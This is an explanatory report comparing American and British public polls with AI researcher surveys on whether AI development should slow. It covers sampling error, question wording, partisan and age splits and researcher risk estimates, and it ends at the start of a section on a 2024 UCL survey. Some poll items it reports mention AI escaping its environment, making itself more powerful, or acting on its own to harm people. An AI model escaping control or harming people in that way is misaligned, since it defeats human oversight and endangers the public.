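# Comparing public and expert survey attitudes toward slowing AI development

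## The gap between public and expert opinion, and four explanations of it

Survey researchers have asked people what they think of artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 such questions from 218 studies that ran between 2014 and 2023. A small but politically important part of this work concerns whether AI development should go faster, go slower, or continue at its current pace. Pollsters put that question to the general public, and other teams put it to experts, most often researchers who publish on AI.

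The gap is the difference between the share of the public and the share of experts who want AI development slowed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast in a late September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that in October 2023 only 34.7% of AI researchers preferred slower progress, while 38.4% preferred faster. These figures put the gap at about 29 percentage points, which justifies a more careful comparison but is close to worthless as a measurement. The surveys were three years apart, only Americans answered the later one, and saying AI is moving too fast is not quite the same as picking "somewhat slower" from a list of five speeds.

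Governments are already deciding whether to slow AI development. By autumn 2026, some heads and senior scientists of the firms that build the most capable AI systems were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and President Trump was resisting one for fear of losing ground to China, as Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A government making this decision has to know how much weight to give the public, which wants AI slowed, and researchers, who are divided. If the public has misjudged the danger, better information might close the gap. If the public sees the danger about as researchers do but minds it more, information will change nothing, and in a democracy the public's priorities have a strong claim. Dreksler and colleagues argue that public opinion bears both on where AI policy should go and on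 where it will go. The second is a reason to listen even if the public is mistaken, because people vote on their opinions either way.

### Samples and their errors

Most of the figures for public opinion come from either probability samples or opt-in panels. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, which makes it possible to calculate the sampling error. In the United States, pollsters often pick home addresses at random and write to the households, inviting people to join a panel that answers occasional questionnaires. AP-NORC's 64% comes from a panel recruited at random. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, whom survey firms find through sources such as advertisements and reward sites. The pollster weights their answers, counting some more heavily than others so that the sample resembles the population on traits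 such as age and education. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), uses an opt-in sample of 1,007 likely voters from online panels, surveyed over two days in June 2026. It weights responses by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gives less weight to anyone who failed an attention check.

In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center compared three probability panels with three opt-in samples by giving the same questionnaire to nearly 30,000 adults and checking the answers against 28 benchmarks from government data. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports that the probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who click "yes" whatever the question. About 8% of opt-in respondents answered yes to at least 10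 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1% or 2% on the probability panels. If a pollster asks "do you support a pause?", people who answer this way are all counted as supporters.

A poll's margin of error covers only the chance involved in sampling. A margin of ±3 points at the usual 95% level means that if the pollster ran the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true figure, as Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n), which for AP-NORC's 2,140 adults would be 2.1 points. AP-NORC gives 2.9, probably because weighting reduces precision. When two separate surveys are compared, their margins combine. Two results at ±3 each give a difference with a margin of √(3² + 3²), or about ±4.2 points, so sampling chance does not explain a gap of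 29 points.

Errors other than sampling error might explain the gap. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results and found that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, compared with the 5% expected from chance alone. Morris and Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) both give the rule of thumb that the real uncertainty is about double the stated margin. Doubling is probably cautious for polls about AI, because election pollsters also have to guess who will vote. Even with the margin doubled, the American figure is between 58% and 70%, still a majority.

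The most worrying error is non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. Its size is the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by the difference in opinion between the two groups. If 85% don't answer, and support for slowing AI development is 10 points higher among them than among those who do, the survey understates support by 8.5 points. If support is the same in both groups, there is no bias, however low the response rate.

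Response rates in both the public and expert surveys are low enough for nonresponse bias to matter. For a July 2026 survey on the same panel that produced the 64%, AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports a recruitment rate of 24.9% and a completion rate of 29.7%, which multiply to a cumulative response rate of 7.4%. Grace and colleagues received responses from 15% of the researchers they reached. They kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views on AI risk, and their checks found no bias large enough to change the results much. Weighting corrects some of the bias in public surveys, but only when pollsters weight on a trait correlated with the opinion being measured. In Pew's 2021 test, all three probability panels overstated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, even after weighting for voter registration. People who join panels are unusually engaged citizens,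 and nobody knows for certain whether engaged citizens are also unusually worried about AI.

### Three groups of experts

"Expert" is a looser term than "public". Most surveys of experts have sampled people who publish AI research at universities or companies. Grace and colleagues, for instance, wrote to everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. These researchers know how AI systems work, but Grace and colleagues describe them as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". They also have no special training in economics or international politics, which are both relevant to judging whether a slowdown would do any good.

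Company leaders and their staff form another group, with more inside knowledge and a direct stake. In July 2026, staff from several rival firms signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "pace" AI development. But Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that many of the signers did not want a pause.

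Specialists in AI safety or policy are another group of experts, who study the risks and the rules but don't necessarily build AI. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Policy specialists are more divided. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 foreign-policy experts, who disagreed about almost everything except the weakness of AI governance. Only 5% expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with the technology.

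*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) put the same questions to safety researchers, academics and industry staff. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Most safety researchers said humanity should build AI that outdoes the best human scientists "eventually, but not soon", while industry staff were more divided. Only 111 people took part, and about ten of them were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme, so the exact averages deserve little weight. The direction of the difference is believable, however, and it means that survey results about what "experts" want depend a good deal on which experts were invited.

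### Four meanings of support for slowing

Here, "slowing" means any reduction in the pace of AI development, up to and including a pause, meaning a full halt. Polls tend to combine four different opinions about slowing. A person may think the pace is too fast without favoring any remedy. A person may want regulation, which need not slow anything. For example, a rule that chatbots must identify themselves to users doesn't affect research. A person may want a pause, which goes much further. Or a person may want superintelligence prohibited but be happy for the rest of AI to develop quickly.

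Respondents distinguish between slowing AI and stopping it when a poll lets them. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, is that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. However, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, reported in October 2025 that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Given those shares, at least a third of adults must support both. These views are consistent if people want a pause first and slow development afterwards. The overlap could also occur if many people used each question to express general caution.

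Some polls ask about slowing AI and banning it together. Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that 68% of likely voters backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a regulator exists and permanently ban superintelligence, so the result doesn't show how much support each measure has. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) handles this better, with separate scales for slowing AI and for banning its most advanced forms. But two of the three statements in the slowing scale concern "government regulation that slows down AI development", so a respondent who wants AI slower but dislikes government will get a middling score.

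### A decision rule

Whether slowing is a good idea depends on what it would prevent and what it would cost. The simplest way to put this is as a comparison of expected values. Slowing is worthwhile when

(reduction in the chance of harm) × (size of the harm) > (benefits lost by delay)

or, in symbols, Δp × H > B. Dividing both sides by H gives Δp > B/H, so each person has a threshold. Someone who thinks the harm would be 100 times as bad as the delay should favour slowing if it cuts the chance of that harm by more than one percentage point. The rule is crude. It ignores who bears the losses, and it lumps together harms as different as unemployment and extinction, which really need a separate Δp and H each. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, worries most about losing work to self-driving trucks, and his answer to a pollster may have nothing to do with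 the dangers that occupy safety researchers.

The rule is crude, but it shows that the case for slowing depends on how much slowing would reduce the risk, not on the level of risk alone. The median researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 5% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes such as human extinction, yet slightly more of the researchers preferred faster progress than slower. These answers are consistent if the researchers doubted that a slower pace would help. The Trump administration's objection also concerns whether slowing would help. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury's reply: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In terms of the rule, this is a claim that if America slows alone, Δp is close to zero, or even negative.

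### Four explanations

People can disagree about the probability, Δp, or about the valuation, B/H. The four explanations of the gap differ on where the disagreement lies and who is right.

According to the *lay error* explanation, people overestimate how much danger a slower pace would remove. With the right figure, many of them would fall below their own threshold and stop asking for a slowdown. Many AI researchers lean toward this view. In the 2023 survey, 54.7% of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks to misunderstandings of AI research, either "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". This result shows what researchers think of the public, but it doesn't show that the researchers are right.

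*Different values* would produce a gap even if both groups agreed on every probability. A worker who expects to lose a job and gain little from new technology has a large H and a small B. A scientist who expects AI to speed up medicine, and whose career depends on it, has a large B. Neither is mistaken, and more facts about AI would not make them agree.

The *distrust* explanation is that people discount experts' assurances that AI is under control when they estimate how likely it is to be dangerous. This can be rational. Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that a system is dangerous. A disinterested specialist would call it safe nine times in ten if it is safe and three times in ten if it is dangerous, so on hearing "safe" the listener should drop to about 8%. A specialist whose salary depends on the answer might say "safe" nine times in ten either way, in which case the listener learns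 nothing and should stay at 20%. Dreksler and colleagues find that public trust in technology companies to govern AI well is often only low to middling, which gives the explanation some support. But it applies only when there is reassurance to discount, and company leaders who call for a slowdown are offering less of it.

*Better calibration*, the reverse of the lay error explanation, is the possibility that the public's probabilities are nearer the truth than the experts'. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about one in ten of the things a well-calibrated person calls 10% likely will happen. Nobody can check this directly for a catastrophe that happens once or never, and most poll respondents have not stated a probability. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, those who supplied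 dates for given probabilities gave an even chance within 17 years, while those who supplied probabilities for given dates gave an even chance within 34 years. This inconsistency is a reason to doubt the researchers' forecasts, but it does not show that the public's forecasts are good.

Several of these explanations can hold at once. Different values are compatible with any of the others. Distrust can make people's views more or less accurate, depending on whether the reassurance they distrust was sound. Only lay error and better calibration conflict, and even then each could be true of different harms. For example, the public might be right about jobs and wrong about extinction, or the reverse.

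Testing the four explanations starts with collecting the figures for the public and for experts, with their dates and exact wording. The next step is to find questions that both groups answered in the same words at about the same time, because otherwise a difference between questionnaires can be mistaken for a difference of opinion. The figures then need to be corrected for wording, timing and nonresponse. The explanations make different predictions about any gap that remains. If lay error explains it, support for slowing should fall as people learn more. If values explain it, the gap should persist between members of the public and experts who give the same probabilities. If distrust explains it, support for slowing should be strongest among people who trust the experts least. If the public is better calibrated, it should have the better record on forecasts that have already come due.

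## What American and British polls ask about the pace of AI, and what they find

Pollsters measure support for slowing AI most directly by asking whether it is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Three American pollsters asked this in 2026, and each found that more than 60% of adults chose "too fast". Pollsters have also asked whether people would prefer caution if it meant delayed breakthroughs or a Chinese lead, and whether they support particular laws, pauses and bans. The cautious answer is nearly always more popular, but the margin depends heavily on what the pollster proposes.

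### Pace questions in the United States

Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults on its randomly recruited panel about the pace of AI between 17 and 23 February 2026, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues report in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). YouGov asked about it twice for *The Economist*, in early May and at the end of the month, using its opt-in panel. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone in late September, and asked about AI technology in the United States rather than AI in general, according to Labow. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives the exact split of AP-NORC's answers.

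| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov for *The Economist* | 9–11 May | 71% | – | 2% | – |
| YouGov for *The Economist* | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The share of respondents answering "too fast" is almost the same in the two randomly recruited panels as in YouGov's later poll of volunteers. Respondents who carelessly click "yes" probably affect this question less, because none of its three answers is a "yes".

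The other answers are less consistent. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% said "too fast" in Pew's poll and 74% in YouGov's later one, but only 65% did in AP-NORC's. The share who said "too slow" was also four times as high in AP-NORC's poll as in Pew's. One possible reason is that Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and people without that option tend to choose the middle answer or guess. The mention of the United States may also have reminded some respondents of the race with China, or opinion may have shifted between February and September. Still, few people want AI to go faster. "Too fast" answers outnumbered "too slow" ones by eight to one in AP-NORC's poll and by about thirty to one in Pew's.

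YouGov's two results, from polls only three weeks apart, differ by six points. If each had a margin of error of about ±3 points, that difference would be slightly more than sampling chance normally produces. However, YouGov describes the two questions as similar, not identical, and a small change in wording could account for the rest. A difference of five or six points between two polls is therefore weak evidence that people changed their minds.

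Most people who say AI is moving too fast are not thinking of human extinction, or at least don't regard it as certain. In YouGov's later poll, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Those who agreed could make up at most a third of the people who said "too fast". Respondents weren't especially impressed by current systems either, since 43% thought AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, and 17% thought it was better.

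Pew's respondents had more ordinary worries. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Asked about the next 20 years, 40% expected AI to be bad for society, 16% expected it to be good, and 31% expected it to be equally good and bad. Since 63% said "too quickly", at least 23% of adults would probably welcome a slower pace without expecting AI to do more harm than good. A person can think a technology will probably turn out well and still want more time to deal with the ways it might not.

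AP-NORC also asked what the government should aim for. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. Most gave that rating to limiting environmental harm and to growing the economy. About half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Politicians who defend a fast pace because China won't wait are therefore appealing to the lowest-rated of these goals, although respondents could call every goal important and did not have to choose between them.

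### Questions that name a cost

A trade-off question mentions a drawback of the option it offers, such as slower progress or falling behind China. It should be a harder test of support for slowing AI, because it gives respondents who favor caution only when it has no drawbacks a reason to say no.

Gallup asked American adults to choose between rules for AI and faster development in a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall, September 2025) reports that 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities then develop more slowly. Another 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Most chose rules over speed even though 79% of adults in the same survey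 said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The sponsor's interest in competition makes the result more persuasive than it would be from a group campaigning for regulation.

Fox News mentioned China in its poll question about the pace of AI development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. One Democratic and one Republican polling firm interviewed 1,001 voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, between 12 and 15 December 2025, with a margin of error of ±3 points.

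In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% of respondents wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly and accept mistakes along the way (Axios, *Americans to business*, 2025).

Support for caution is higher in the trade-off polls than in the pace polls, even though the trade-off questions mention a drawback of caution. This is probably because they have no middle answer. In Pew's February poll, 35% of adults thought the pace was about right or weren't sure. If half of them leaned towards caution when forced to choose, support for caution would rise from 63% to about 80%, the level Gallup and Fox News found. The extra support probably comes from people with no strong objection to the current pace, so counting them all as wanting a slowdown would be a mistake.

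The wording of some questions also favours the slower option. "Careful" does not mean slow, and a fast developer might sincerely claim to be careful. Axios Harris paired slowness with getting it right and speed with mistakes, so respondents who doubted that slower companies would make fewer mistakes had no suitable answer. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), compiled by the campaign group Public Citizen, includes a July 2024 AI Policy Institute poll with the same problem. The careful option in that poll involved keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and the fast option was racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful option.

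These questions vary B, the benefits lost by delay in the decision rule, but assume that caution reduces the risk, which the Trump administration disputes. People who answered the Fox News question had to consider only whether American caution was worth losing some of a lead, not whether it would be futile. The questions also don't specify how long the delay would last, though someone might be willing to wait an extra year for a new cancer drug but not an extra twenty.

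### Regulation, pauses and bans

In some polls, more Americans want more regulation than say AI is moving too fast, while in others the shares are about equal. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In a poll released on 30 March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the government was doing enough, and 74% said no, 13% said yes and 13% didn't know. Quinnipiac's yes/no question gave respondents no way to express mild satisfaction, which may explain some of the nine-point difference.

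Neither pollster asked about rules that would slow AI. A January 2025 question from the AI Policy Institute comes closer, because it described a government board that would have to approve advanced models before companies deployed them. Public Citizen reports that 73% favoured the board, with equal support among Democrats and Republicans, and 7% wanted no regulation of AI.

In the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 survey, support fell as the proposal got stricter. According to Public Citizen, 64% supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, while 17% said nobody should ever develop "expert-level" AI, the less advanced of two kinds in the survey. Another 40% wanted development of expert-level AI halted until someone proves it safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. The requirement to prove safety is vague, and probably attracts both people who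 think a proof would take a few months and people who think it would take forever.

Superintelligence is less popular. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026 and defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Opposing companies building it is a weaker position than supporting a legal ban, because it leaves open whether a government laboratory might build it. Yet the Sanders–Casar bill, which includes a ban on superintelligence, had 68% support in the poll that Common Dreams reported, perhaps because voters liked its other measures more than the ban.

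In a September 2026 poll, CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Many of those who worry evidently still want development slowed rather than stopped. A plausible reason is optimism about scientific advances, which CBS News also found in the poll.

### British polls

British polls cover laws and worries about AI more than the speed of its development. The best-known results come from a YouGov survey of 2,344 adults on 16 and 17 January 2025 for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. Smaller majorities supported bans: 75% for AI that can escape its environment, 63% for AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful,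 and 60% for "smarter-than-human" AI.

The same people answered all these questions, so the 27-point drop from the first proposal to the last means that at least 27% of the British adults polled wanted proof of safety without wanting to outlaw smarter-than-human AI.

How much slowing the 87% would accept depends on what they count as proof. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, told Perrigo that developers should not pursue superintelligent systems until people know how to prove they are safe. Taken literally, that would pause work on superintelligence for an unknown length of time. A respondent who was thinking of something like crash tests for a new car could support the same law and expect hardly any delay.

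ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence", the closest the poll came to a question about pace. The phrase could mean stopping development altogether or only slowing it. Support was 13 points higher than for a ban on smarter-than-human AI, which would be odd if respondents saw those words and understood a full stop, so some of them probably wanted development slowed. ControlAI advocates several of the measures in the poll, including licensing (71%) and the monitoring of large computing clusters (76%). That is no reason to distrust YouGov's fieldwork, but a sponsor who wanted to find the limits of public support would also have asked about drawbacks.

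In a 2024 survey by the polling firm Public First, more British adults opposed a ban on new AI research than supported one. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that this was the only policy with more opponents than supporters. Majorities backed labels on AI content, legal liability for AI companies, limits on exports of advanced AI and disclosure of information about models. Only 21% thought creating superintelligence was a good idea, and 40% didn't know that leading AI companies were trying to do it. British adults therefore seem to have wanted AI research to continue without the pursuit of superintelligence. This fits the ControlAI figures, because a ban on all new research would rule out medical uses that people can easily picture, whereas nobody yet has smarter-than-human AI to lose.

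Polls in 2026 found wariness about AI, although many people saw both risks and benefits. Britain's official statistics agency, ONS (2026), surveyed adults in Great Britain between 3 and 28 June and found that 38% thought AI brought more risks than benefits, 13% thought it brought more benefits than risks, 43% thought the two were equal and 5% didn't know. Asked whether AI would benefit them personally, 36% agreed, 27% disagreed and 37% neither agreed nor disagreed. King's College London (2026) reported a survey of 2,000 people aged 16 or over, conducted from 16 to 22 April, in which 48% said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, 41% were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Even so, more people expected to use AI in future than not (43% to 26%).

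Greenberg's *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI* quotes Elena Simperl, a professor who directs the university's AI institute, as saying that the British public isn't asking people to slow down on AI but "to do it better". The findings that prompted her remark concern lost jobs, recession and civil unrest, and they don't show whether the public wants a slower pace. Six in ten people expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but someone who expects that might want retraining, a slower pace, or both. The ControlAI poll suggests that many people would accept a slower pace if it came with proof of safety. Simperl is right, though, that worrying about a technology is different from wanting to delay it, and a British figure comparable to AP-NORC's 64% would need a question about pace.

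### The trend since 2023

In August 2023, YouGov polled voters for the AI Policy Institute and found that 72% preferred slowing down AI development. Public Citizen, which reports this figure, also cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% of Americans agreed that development needs to slow down. Support for slowing ranged from 63% to 71% in the 2026 polls on pace, so it looks flat or slightly lower than three years earlier.

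The comparison is rough because the 2023 sample was of voters, the 2026 pace polls covered all adults, and the questions differed. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a statement, a format that tends to produce agreement. In the same poll, 76% agreed that people need to keep up with the advancement of AI. These differences could easily hide a real change of several points in either direction.

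Other measures suggest that concern has grown. Balara reports that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years. That change is larger than sampling error would normally produce if the earlier Fox News poll also had a margin of about ±3 points. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. In September 2024, YouGov found that 72% wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points from a similar poll the year before.

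Gallup (2026) found, however, that Americans' attitudes towards AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. By September 2026, YouGov was reporting rising worry in both the United States and Britain, in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The British article followed a week of public warnings about the risks, so some of the rise in Britain may fade.

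Worry can rise while support for slowing stays level because a three-answer question records which side people are on but not how strongly they feel. Someone who found the pace slightly too fast in 2023 and finds it terrifying now gives the same answer both times. The pace people are judging has also changed, and those who would have been content with the 2023 pace might well object to the present one. Respondents also have more experience with AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, compared with 18% in 2023, though Pew altered the question slightly in between. A majority has therefore continued to support slowing AI as it went from something most people had only heard about to something nearly half of them use.

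### Differences by party and age

Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans think AI is moving too fast, but the gap between them varies widely between polls. In YouGov's poll at the end of May 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said "too quickly", a gap of five points (independents were lowest, at 59%). In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought so, a gap of 22 points. If each party made up about 40% of AP-NORC's sample, the margin of error on that gap would be about ±6.5 points, so sampling error would not explain it.

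It is harder to say whether the partisan gap grew over the summer. Republicans may have followed Trump, who had publicly opposed a slowdown by the time AP-NORC published its results. The reference to AI in the United States could also have made some Republicans think of national competition, which they rate as more important than Democrats do. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, which suggests a real divide by then. But that question was about risk, and the parties may have differed on it in May as well. The parties were closer on safety rules in 2025, when Vigers and Lall found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans would keep the rules even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

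The results by age are less consistent. Young adults use AI more than their elders, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of those under 30 expected it to be bad for society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 or over. Fox News and AP-NORC also found more caution or concern among people under 30 than among older voters or adults. YouGov and Axios Harris seem to have found the opposite. In YouGov's poll, 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older people, and in the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers favoured slower AI, compared with 74% of Generation Z.

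The polls conflict partly because they group ages differently. Axios Harris found the least support for slowing AI among millennials, at 63%, who were then roughly 29 to 44 years old. Splitting a sample at 45 combines them with the more worried under-30s, which makes young people look less worried than they are. Age grouping doesn't explain why boomers were the most cautious group in the Axios Harris poll while voters aged 65 or over were among the less cautious in the Fox News poll. The alternatives to caution may have mattered. In the Fox News question, the alternative was a lead over China, which older and more conservative voters tend to value. In the Axios Harris question, it involved mistakes, which few people of any age want. Even so, a majority of every age group that YouGov and Axios Harris reported favored caution.

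### How much the issue matters to voters

A widespread opinion can still have little political influence if people care more about other things. When the ONS asked adults in June 2026 about the important issues facing the country, the most common answers were the cost of living (88%), the NHS (78%) and the economy (70%). On these figures, a British government that did nothing about the pace of AI would be neglecting a concern that many voters share, but not one of their three most common concerns.

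American polls give less direct evidence of how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues. Public Citizen cites a January 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI. A question like this mentions only one issue, so it shows which side voters take but not whether they would give up a tax cut to get regulation. Mousicos suggested before the November 2026 midterms that fears about AI could influence the result, but the Bryson Gillette figures she reported concern people's views on superintelligence and control, not how they decide their vote.

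Neither American party had much of an advantage on AI that autumn. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Voters who wanted AI slowed therefore had no obvious party to choose, which left room for a politician to take up their position.

AI may influence elections more through its local and economic effects than through voters' views on its overall pace. In YouGov's poll at the end of May 2026, 60% of Americans opposed building data centres in their own communities, and 24% supported it. Fortune reported in October that data centres had become prominent in major races. In Britain, the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that 54% of adults were worried about employment, 13 points more than a year earlier, and that one in three thought AI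 could put their job at risk. Voters with either concern might support slowing AI, but they might also be satisfied without a slowdown if the data centre were built elsewhere or their jobs were secure.

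## What surveys of AI researchers find about the preferred pace

When large surveys last asked AI researchers about the pace of AI, in 2023 and 2024, neither slowing down nor speeding up had majority support, but opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. If that holds for researchers in general, the gap between them and the 64% of American adults who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast is less than 14 points, about half the gap in the 2023 figures. The new result's reliability depends on whom the survey invited, because a sample full of safety specialists would easily produce a majority for slowing. The 2023 and 2024 figures are dated,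 but they come from thousands of researchers and well-documented methods, so they are still the best evidence of how researchers divide and why.

### The AI Impacts survey of October 2023

Grace and colleagues ran their survey for AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on existential risks such as human extinction. They asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

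| Preferred rate of AI progress | Share of researchers, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Almost 80% of researchers wanted AI development to continue at its current speed, somewhat slower or somewhat faster. "Somewhat slower" was the most popular single answer, but the faster options led the slower ones by 3.7 points overall because "much faster" had three times the support of "much slower". The margin of error on that lead would be about ±3.2 points if all 2,778 respondents answered the question, and wider if it went to a random fraction of them, as most of the survey's questions did. The two groups are therefore best treated as equal in size.

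The Trump administration's objection that China would carry on while America waited does not apply here, because the question assumes that all projects change speed together. A researcher who wants the whole world to slow down, but thinks an American slowdown would be futile, should still answer "slower". Support for a slowdown by the United States alone would therefore probably have been lower than 34.7%. The question is also about what researchers hope for, and someone can hope for slower progress while opposing any law that would bring it about.

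Researchers agreed much more about safety research, meaning work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks. Grace and colleagues found that 70% wanted society to give it higher priority, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. A third wanted it to have "much more" priority, according to AI Impacts. Since about 35% preferred slower progress, at least 35% must have wanted more safety research without wanting AI to slow down. That position makes sense for anyone who thinks safety work can keep up if it gets more money and people.

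The survey's estimates of extinction risk are better known than its figures on pace, but they depend more on how the question is worded. Each respondent answered one of three questions about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer to the basic version was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for this version, which is above the median because some researchers gave much higher figures. Limiting the question to the next 100 years left the median at 5%, but naming human inability to control AI as the cause raised it to 10%. The 10% median is inconsistent with the basic version's 5%, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, which also includes causes such as AI helping someone to engineer a virus.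 No individual contradicted themselves, since each answered only one version, but naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

Grace and colleagues found that 68% of researchers thought good long-run outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, which helps to explain why so few wanted much slower progress. Still, 48% of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Grace and colleagues didn't ask whether extra time would reduce that chance.

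More than half of researchers (55%) attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstanding of AI research, while 29% answered "somewhat" and 17% answered "not much" or "hardly at all". But when Grace and colleagues asked how much concern particular scenarios deserve over the next 30 years, 86% of researchers answered "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, as did 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Attributing people's concerns to misunderstanding is therefore not the same as saying that AI is harmless. Researchers may think that the public worries about the wrong risks, or about the right ones for bad reasons. Because the question refers only to "people's concerns", some respondents may also have been thinking of journalists, or of colleagues who talk about extinction.

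### The University College London survey of summer 2024

In the next large survey, a team at University College London (UCL) asked 4,260 researchers about their values and their views of the public. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation published the first results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). A later analysis, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), focuses on risks.

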